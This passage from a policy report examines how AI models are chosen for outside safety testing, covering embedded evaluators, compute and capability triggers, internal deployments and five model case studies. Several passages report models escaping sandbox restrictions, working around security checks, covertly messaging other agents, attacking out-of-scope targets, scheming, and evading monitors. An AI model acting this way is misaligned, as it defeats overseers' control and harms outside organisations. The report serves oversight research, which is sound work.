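Comparing answers one by one can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose two versions of a model each get 70 of 100 questions right. They could miss different questions, and if their mistakes didn't overlap at all, there would be 60 questions that only one version got right. A rule based on average scores would treat the versions as the same, while a rule based on individual answers would flag the second for a closer look. The second rule would also flag harmless differences, and a model's answers can vary between attempts even if nobody has changed it.

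Measuring how much a model has changed still depends on asking the right questions. Comparing GPT-4o's answers to mathematics problems would probably have shown little change in April 2025, while a few dozen conversations in which users asked for praise might have shown a lot. Any fixed list of questions that left out Betley and colleagues' trigger phrase would miss the behavior that the phrase sets off.

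Cost is a smaller obstacle, because a developer can run the same automated questions on every version and compare the results with those of the last version that outsiders tested. This approach is harder to apply to downstream modifiers. Someone who has fine-tuned an open model on a single rented chip could probably run a set of automated questions, but the Commission would have to write the questions, decide how large a difference matters, and find a way to check the results of thousands of people it doesn't know about. Modifiers can often work out a compute figure in an afternoon, which largely explains why the guidelines use one.

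## Which models have outsiders tested, and would the rules have chosen them?

In practice, a testing body examines a model either because the developer offers it before release or because the model is already public and the testers choose it. The testers publish broad aims but few criteria for choosing models. A developer that doesn't want outsiders to see an unreleased model can usually withhold it.

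### How a model reaches the testers

The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024. It said it would choose models by estimating how much harm their capabilities could do to national security and society, taking into account how accessible they were. It would test openly released models as well as closed ones. The approach has no threshold or ranking, so outsiders cannot check whether the Institute follows it.

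The UK AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation to test models before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to testing, and the Institute later reported "real engagement" from them. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the Institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) described the first batch, which covered five models from major laboratories under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Readers couldn't tell which companies had taken part or why the Institute had picked those models. The Institute has since named models in many of its reports.

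NIST gave no criteria for choosing models when it announced the American agreements of May 2026. The closest it came was to refer to directives from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan. Under these, the US centre is to assess foreign rivals' systems as well as American ones, and the plan singles out Chinese frontier models. Country of origin therefore works as a trigger for testing in the United States, although it isn't one of the four families in section 1 and is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

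Developers also influence what outsiders look for. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company named five organisations that had worked on its tests, which were the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Pattern Labs (a security firm now called Irregular). For o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) and the final candidates for launch. For GPT-5 it coordinated tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyber attack. The outside teams used their own methods, but OpenAI decided which areas to cover.

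METR tries not to depend on individual releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved which confidential material could appear. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically. This approach selects companies first, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, and then only the strongest models inside each one, so it would leave out a weaker model with worse behaviour.

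Apollo Research has mostly tested models around the time of their release. Its *Scheming research* lists the assessments it has contributed to developers' system cards, including a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that compared the model with its predecessors and with pre-release checkpoints. Apollo objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. By then a company's staff may have been using the model for months.

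### How many models they have tested

MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reported the Institute's total for its first year. The Institute says it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, which implies that it tested roughly as many in its second year as in its first. It may still have done more work in the second year, because some of the tests presumably became much longer.

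The American centre's total of more than 40 evaluations includes models that nobody outside their developers could use in May 2026. The centre has published only a few of its results. METR and Apollo list their reports individually. Adding these lists together would overcount the tested models, because the bodies often test the same ones. If OpenAI's survey answer describes o3's testing accurately, five organisations tested it, while many other models had no known outside tester.

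Concentrating tests on the strongest models makes sense if they are the most dangerous, but a fifth team testing the same flagship may learn less than the first team to test a weaker model whose safeguards nobody has checked. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the expert effort needed to break them differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

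### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside teams who work within the company with much the same access as its risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". Both companies were under pressure after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that much of what Amodei described had been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is true of risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting, but less true of the use of outside evaluators, which companies commit to only through the voluntary Code. Neither the Act nor the Code provides for evaluators to work inside a company with a company laptop.

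On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to companies to police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

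- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keeps them from getting into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix what it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

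The accord has no trigger for testing any particular model. Its third layer concerns a company's controls, so a company could satisfy it by having an auditor read procedures and sample the monitoring logs without ever measuring what a model can do. The accord also names no common auditor or method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually fill some of these gaps.

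### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the terms METR received in October. Six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

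Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier and needs permission to publish. This is odd because Anthropic ranks biological weapons among the most serious risks in its own policy, though it says it may widen SecureBio's rights after the review.

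The arrangement with METR comes closest to letting the testers choose the models because, as section 4 noted, their access doesn't depend on a jump in capability. But six people can't examine everything, so they need a rule for deciding what to examine first. Because they aren't allowed to see a model's architecture, they may be unable to use its design to check how much compute its training took. They could still estimate the total from chips and training time if they can see those records.

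Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and some have other business with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, which Anthropic named first, has run a joint business group with the company since December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the laboratories they assess. It would be hard to argue that Accenture meets the EU Code's requirement of financial independence.

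### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counted four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a different task:

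- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.
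- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its embedded staff and for any additional access. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but can't publish anything about it. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

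Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses a similar right to explain its limits in public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

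Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and questions whether any such arrangement is independent if the company sets each assessor's terms. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article has a point about scope, since OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but insists that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

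OpenAI's choice of a training run for METR is a kind of compute trigger. Section 3 showed that ranking whole models by compute can put the wrong one first, but ranking reinforcement learning runs by size may be a better guide to misalignment. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour whatever the grader rewards over what users want as reinforcement learning goes on, and a longer run gives that tendency more time to develop. OpenAI chooses the model, but METR will set its own priorities within the run.

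At the start of December, neither company's embedded evaluators had published a full assessment of a model, and most of OpenAI's pilots had barely begun. The contract terms are therefore still the main evidence of whether embedding will change which models get tested.

### Five models and the triggers

The next table applies the triggers to five models. The first three came out before or just after the EU's duties began, so much of the exercise is hypothetical. "Estimate" marks calculated or inferred figures. Models marked "None published" may still have had unpublished tests.

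| Model and release | Training compute | Developer's judgement | Results at release | Reach | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 3.3 × 10^24 before reinforcement learning (estimate); below both lines | Comparable with OpenAI's o1 | 79.8% on a mathematics competition; o1 got 79.2% | Open weights and a very popular free app | Before: none published. After: several, including the US centre |
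| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Unknown | "Not a frontier model" | 54.6% on a coding benchmark; GPT-4o got 33.2% | Developers at first, ChatGPT users from May | Before: none published. After: Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Probably above 10^25 (estimate); unknown for 10^26 | Not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 | 74.5% on the same coding benchmark; Opus 4 got 72.5% | Paying users and developers | Before: none published. After: METR |
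| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | About 10^25 (estimate), on either side of the line; below 10^26 | Three to six months behind the leaders | Coding scores near those of leading closed models, according to DeepSeek | Open weights | Before: none published. After: British and American government testers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably above both lines (estimate) | First OpenAI model at Critical in cyber security | About 167 on Epoch AI's index; GPT-5 got about 150 | Selected customers first, then paying ChatGPT users | Before: UK AI Security Institute |

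If all the rules had applied to all five models, the EU's 10^25 threshold would have selected Astra, probably Opus 4.1, and possibly GPT-4.1, but not R1. V4-Pro is too close to the threshold to tell. Astra is the only model we can be confident California's threshold would have selected. A trigger based on open weights would have selected only the two DeepSeek models, and one based on the developer's own judgement of danger would have selected Astra.

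#### DeepSeek-R1

The mismatch between compute and capability is sharpest for R1. DeepSeek reported that the base model had 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000, then improved the already good base model until it matched o1 at mathematics. A rule based on total compute couldn't detect this large gain because reinforcement learning added so little to the total.

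Outsiders tested DeepSeek's R1 only after anyone could download it. Within two weeks, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 harmful prompts on the model, and it blocked none. The US centre published its evaluation of R1, a May update and a newer model on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release. With a common jailbreak, the May update complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A test before release could have found this weakness in days, but no rule required one and DeepSeek had not offered the model for testing.

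#### GPT-4.1

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the reason was that it wasn't a frontier model. In May 2025, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke argued that it brought no new ways of interacting with users and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations differed from those for frontier models. OpenAI also began publishing some of its safety scores on a web page.

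This is consistent with the coding result in the table, where GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21 points. OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with the strongest models available, and Google and Anthropic already sold better coding models. GPT-4.1 would be selected under a rule based on a large improvement over the company's previous general model, but not under one based on the frontier.

OpenAI's reasoning is weak because frontier status depends on ability, and a model with ordinary abilities can still have poor safeguards. VentureBeat reported that in summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Reasoning models generally did well. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than o3 to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. GPT-4.1 knew less than the leading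 models, so its help may have been less useful to a real attacker. But system cards exist to report findings like this, and this one came from a competitor four months after GPT-4.1's release.

#### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 was not notably more capable than Opus 4 under the rule described in section 4, and the public evidence supports that. Opus 4.1 came out 75 days after Opus 4, well inside the six-month limit. If effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, it would have risen about 1.7-fold in those 75 days (15^(75/365)), far short of the fourfold threshold. The 2-point gain on the 500 coding problems could also be due to chance, since two equally good models would often differ by up to 5 points if their errors were independent. METR later estimated the length of software task that each model completes half the time at about 1 hour 45 minutes for Opus 4.1 and 1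 hour 20 minutes for Opus 4, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

Anthropic ran some of its automated tests anyway and kept the stricter safeguards it had adopted for Opus 4. Outsiders had examined Opus 4 before its release. Apollo found so much scheming in an early version that it advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic then changed the training.

The compute column gives a different result because it is based on a model's total training compute, while Anthropic's rule is based on how much a model has changed from earlier ones. A law that selects every model above 10^25 FLOP will select each small update of a large model, which is why the EU Code needs its exemption for similarly safe models. Under the guidelines' broad definition, Opus 4.1 probably also counts as the same model as Opus 4 if the two share pre-training. It would then keep the grace period until August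 2027, even though it came out three days after the EU's duties began.

I think this is the best use of a novelty rule among the five cases. The rule saved testers' time because they had recently tested a very similar model.

#### DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek says V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. Later training would need to add only about 6% to take it over the EU line, and reinforcement learning, together with the private synthetic data that the EU also counts, could easily add that much. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so DeepSeek could honestly report a figure on either side of the line.

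DeepSeek said V4-Pro trailed the leading models by three to six months. The UK Institute later estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber security, and the US centre put the overall gap at about eight months. These estimates use different tests, but all place V4-Pro behind the frontier and far ahead of R1. A rule limiting testing to frontier models would have excluded it under any of these estimates. The case for testing it rests on its open weights, for the reasons given in section 6.

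Both governments chose V4-Pro without the developer's help, which they could do only once the model was public. The choice fits the British criteria on accessibility and the American interest in Chinese models.

#### GPT-6 Astra

Nearly all the evidence suggests the rules would have chosen Astra. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training compute, but Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use at least as much as GPT-4.5, which it estimated took more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI also treated Astra as potentially Critical weeks before release.

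Only a trigger based on user numbers would have selected Astra late, because OpenAI began the rollout with selected customers and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported the UK Institute's tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a full simulation, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the results before release, but customers did not see them until the Institute published them on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

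### What five cases can show

A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP can miss strong and widely used models, since it would have missed R1. Outsiders can also find problems in models below the frontier, as they did with GPT-4.1.

Five cases can't show how often either thing happens. These models are on the list because they illustrate disagreements between triggers, and a random set would probably contain more small models on which every rule agrees. Even a random sample of five would be too small to estimate the rates well. If it included no misses, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that five models would include none (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

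The last column is also less certain than it looks, because the US centre has evaluated unreleased models without naming them. One of the developers could have let government testers examine GPT-4.1 or Opus 4.1 in private. The five models come from three companies, and none are from Google, Meta or xAI. The most important outcome is whether an earlier outside test would have prevented harm, and we can't observe that for any of the five. For example, nobody has shown that a criminal did something with R1 that a safer model would have stopped.

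## Which dangerous models does triage miss, and what could catch them?

All five models in section 8 reached the public, so outsiders could eventually examine them. Most triage rules apply only once a model is public, so they may never cover a model that stays inside its company. Triage also misses some models because they are small and specialised, have been given new tools since their last test, are dangerous for their behaviour rather than their abilities, or were put in the wrong class by their developer. As sections 5 and 7 described, it can also miss a model when short tests underrate it or updates change its behaviour.

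### Models that stay inside the company

Developers normally use a new model themselves before anyone else can. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use very capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal versions also tend to have fewer safeguards and more access than the products built from them. A model used by employees may be able to launch training runs or change the company's code, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

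OpenAI disclosed trouble with unreleased models twice in two days in July 2026. On 20 July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. In about an hour, it found a way round the restrictions on its test environment and published them on a public website instead. In another task it worked around a security check, and its written reasoning showed that this was deliberate.

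The evaluations OpenAI ran before internal use missed these behaviours. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is weak evidence that the problem is solved, because OpenAI tested its own fix on failures it already knew about.

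The Hugging Face attack also involved an unreleased model. OpenAI first attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol together with "an even more capable pre-release model", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running the released model played a smaller part. The attack happened during cyber security evaluations with reduced safeguards.

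The research model was about as large as the company's flagship, so a compute threshold would probably have selected it if the rule had covered it. It received no outside testing because nobody planned to sell it. A rule that selects models judged to be a jump in capability might have missed it anyway, because its scale alone gave no sign of an advance.

There was time for a test before the agents broke into Hugging Face. During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages. An agent first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed activity of this kind by the end of the month. A 20-business-day test starting on 26 May would have finished in late June, more than two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's security staff didn't raise the alarm until 19 July.

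### Triggers before release

Some laws already cover companies' internal use of models, but none of those compared here requires outside testing of internal models. Kwon and Casper explain that California and New York require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. The laws also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but don't define the word. Regulators receive no test data and have no independent way to check the summaries.

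*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the EU AI Act. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. Even if the law is read broadly, the EU Code of Practice requires the detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to see mainly the company's general description of its safety procedures.

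A regulator can't request a model it doesn't know exists. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill, for example, would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but the officials would first have to learn which company had built a model worth examining.

One remedy is to make internal use a trigger for safety testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, so the auditor can later confirm that the developer used the model whose fingerprint it filed. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90. It would apply to a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially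 more capable than the last model to finish its wait, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

This proposal would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it exempts safety testing and the agents were in a safety evaluation. It might have helped with the long-horizon model. Ten days is long enough to observe a failure that takes an hour, provided testers set long, realistic tasks with restrictions the model has a reason to break.

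A rule could trigger external review even earlier, during training. The EU Code already expects light tests at chosen stages of training, but the company runs them. A rule could require an external review when training compute passes a threshold or when the company's monitors record a certain rate of rule-breaking. The second trigger fits the Hugging Face case better, because when OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on.

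A behaviour trigger only works if the monitors are on, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the attack happened. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring after studying the incident. A model could also learn to hide its reasoning, and then a falling rate of recorded rule-breaking might mean that the monitors were missing more of it.

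The alternative is to visit each company on a schedule and test whatever is strongest at the time. METR took this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 (section 8). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made one very robust. Four months later, OpenAI's agents did something close to starting a rogue deployment.

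METR had therefore identified the type of danger in advance, although it could not have examined the model responsible, whose training began in May. METR tentatively planned its next round for late 2026, so a model could be trained, used and retired between rounds. The pilot's terms also let any company withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

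Kwon and Casper describe a general trade-off between two kinds of trigger. A functional trigger, such as whether staff rely on a model or whether it can reach sensitive systems, matches the danger well but depends on what the company reports. A mechanical trigger, such as the total computing power spent on running a model, is easier to verify but will select some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. For internal models I would start with mechanical triggers, because a regulator has few other ways of learning that the model exists.

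### Specialised biological models

The laws in section 2 cover general-purpose models, so a highly capable model that works only with DNA or proteins can fall outside them. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released with open weights in 2025, predicts and generates DNA sequences. Its developers report that training it took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold.

King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used versions of Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which is a promising route to new treatments. These viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.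 Still, the work shows that a model far below the EU threshold can help to design a functioning virus.

Protein design tools raise a different concern because they could help dangerous orders get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to check them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern and found that the software missed many of the redesigned versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The case suggests that fixing a safeguard such as this software may sometimes achieve more than testing the model.

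President Biden's revoked order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which Evo 2 exceeds about twentyfold. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Their doubts about such thresholds, described in section 3, apply most to narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. A threshold could make more sense for large models such as ESM3, which are trained like language models on biological sequences, but there is little evidence for this.

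A better trigger for testing may be a model's purpose and training data. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took roughly this approach in 2025, when they graded 57 leading biological tools by their potential for misuse and put 13 in the group needing most attention. A rule could select any model trained on sequences from dangerous human viruses, whatever its size. That rule would depend on honest reports of training data, and it would miss a model trained without those sequences if someone later fine-tuned it on them. Testers would also need different methods, because a model that outputs DNA can't answer questions about laboratory procedures.

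### Old models with new tools or more time

A model's test results go out of date when someone builds better software around it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for reading and editing code, and it solved 12.5% of 2,294 real software problems. It solved only 1.3% when a search system supplied some relevant files and the model wrote its answer in one go. The weights were identical, so a rule requiring only one test per model would have missed the improvement.

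The software around a model can also change how it behaves. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of its July evaluations, it found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Customers who use a model through other software may not get the same protection, so testers should examine it in several set-ups, including a bare one.

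Re-testing on a schedule would catch some of these changes. If each model received a full test every six months and changes happened at random times, the next test would begin three months after a change on average. Fully testing ten models on the market for the EU's four risks twice a year would take 1,600 team-days a year, the work of six to seven teams. Testers could avoid much of this work by repeating only the tests whose results a new tool might change.

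Re-testing after an incident costs less and uses better information. Under the EU Code, an incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige a signatory to reassess its own, as section 7 noted. A signatory must normally send the AI Office its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cyber security breach. The AI Office could then ask other companies whether their models could do the same.

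This trigger depends on information being shared within the company. At OpenAI, the team that noticed the warning signs in late May knew things that the leaders responsible for the security response in July did not. An incident trigger also requires something to go wrong, so it is a poor safeguard against the rarest and worst outcomes.

Scheduled tests may matter more if models start to learn continuously. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion column, describes a hypothetical small model that a law firm trains on every document it handles until the model is expert at finding loopholes. The model might stay below every threshold, and a test before release would measure only what it could do at that time. Developers have not yet sold models like this widely, so this gap is still hypothetical.

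### Harmful tendencies

Capability-based rules don't help testers find models that behave badly for reasons other than capability. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. The company blamed changed instructions that had been live for about 16 hours and said that the underlying language model wasn't the cause. Nobody had trained a new model, and Grok's reach was the same as the day before, so none of the four families of trigger in section 1 would have prompted testing in time.

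If four of 40 models have a harmful tendency unrelated to capability, testers who examine the ten most capable models will find one of the four on average, the same as if they had picked ten at random. They could do worse than random if developers put more safety work into their flagships than into cheaper models, and the case of GPT-4.1 in section 8 is consistent with that.

Ranking models by capability still helps identify where a harmful tendency would do the most damage. A deceptive model is more dangerous if it can break into a network than if it can barely write code. But capability rankings don't show which models have such tendencies, which is a reason to run a short, automated behaviour test on every release and every significant change to a product's standing instructions. Such a test would probably have caught Grok's messages, which were easy to provoke. It would miss tendencies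 nobody thought to test for and those that appear only in long tasks, as with OpenAI's long-horizon model.

### Developers that classify their own models

Almost every trigger depends on a judgement or calculation by the developer, who has a reason to end up just below the threshold. Nvidia's response to American export controls shows how a company can design a product around a threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with each other at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. This was legal, and a year later the government rewrote the rule so that it no longer depended on data-exchange speed.

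I know of no proven case in which a developer shaped a model or its paperwork to avoid testing. Trimming a training run to stay under a compute threshold would also weaken the model (see section 3), so I worry more about easier methods, such as calling a strong new model an update, running its screening test with a small budget, or leaving some synthetic data out of the total. Kwon and Casper note that under the Californian and New York laws, each company decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

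The usual answer is to have someone else check. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the re-checks alone achieved.

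A regulator could check compute totals against cloud companies' records and repeat a sample of each developer's screening tests. The EU Code makes the tests easier to check by requiring the report on a model to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An expert reading these could often tell whether a model had failed a task, refused it or run out of budget.

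So far, regulators have mostly relied on paperwork to check companies. The European Commission is still reviewing companies' written replies to its requests. Arab48 notes that the requests are not by themselves evidence of a violation. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Nuclear regulators go much further and station inspectors permanently at American power plants. The best source of information may be staff who know that a classification is wrong. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for them.

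### Testing some unflagged models at random

Section 5's strict screen left about 30 of 40 models unflagged. Suppose testers pick three of those 30 (10%) at random. If exactly one of the 30 is dangerous, they have a 10% chance of picking it. If their full test recognises the danger 80% of the time, their chance of finding it falls to 8%. If three of the 30 are dangerous, they have a 28% chance of picking at least one.

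Testing unflagged models at random is an inefficient way to find dangerous ones. The strict screen missed 1.2 dangerous models on average, and three random tests would catch about 0.12 on average, or one for every 25 full tests. Loosening the screen caught one more for every ten full tests. Random testing is more useful for checking whether the screen works, because only tests of unflagged models can reveal what it missed. But it does this slowly. After five years and 15 clean results, the true share of dangerous models among the unflagged ones could still be as high as 18%.

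These figures leave out deterrence. A developer tempted to misclassify a model has to consider the chance that the model will be drawn for testing. Suppose the developer's sales are $10 billion a year and it faces the EU's maximum fine of 3%, or $300 million. With a 10% chance of being drawn and an 80% chance that testers then notice, the expected fine is $24 million, about 3% of one month's sales. If testing would delay the launch by a month and the delay would cost less than $24 million, honest classification is cheaper. If the delay would cost more, deterring a company that considers only money would take a higher chance of a draw or a larger penalty.

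Evidence from other fields supports the principle more than the 10% figure. In the experiment reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), some Indonesian villages were told that government auditors would certainly check their road projects, while the usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending was about eight percentage points lower in those villages than in the others, where it was nearly 28%. The audits in that experiment were certain, so it doesn't show how well a 10% chance would deter. Random draws also can't deter a developer that has made an honest mistake, or one that the regulator has no power to fine.

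### Combining the rules

Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses user numbers as a first filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

How many dangerous models triage misses depends heavily on whether a model has to meet both triggers or only one. The table uses section 5's invented figures of six dangerous models and 34 others. It assumes that each trigger selects 80% of the dangerous models and 15% of the rest, and that their errors are independent.

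| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 4.8 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Both triggers required | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
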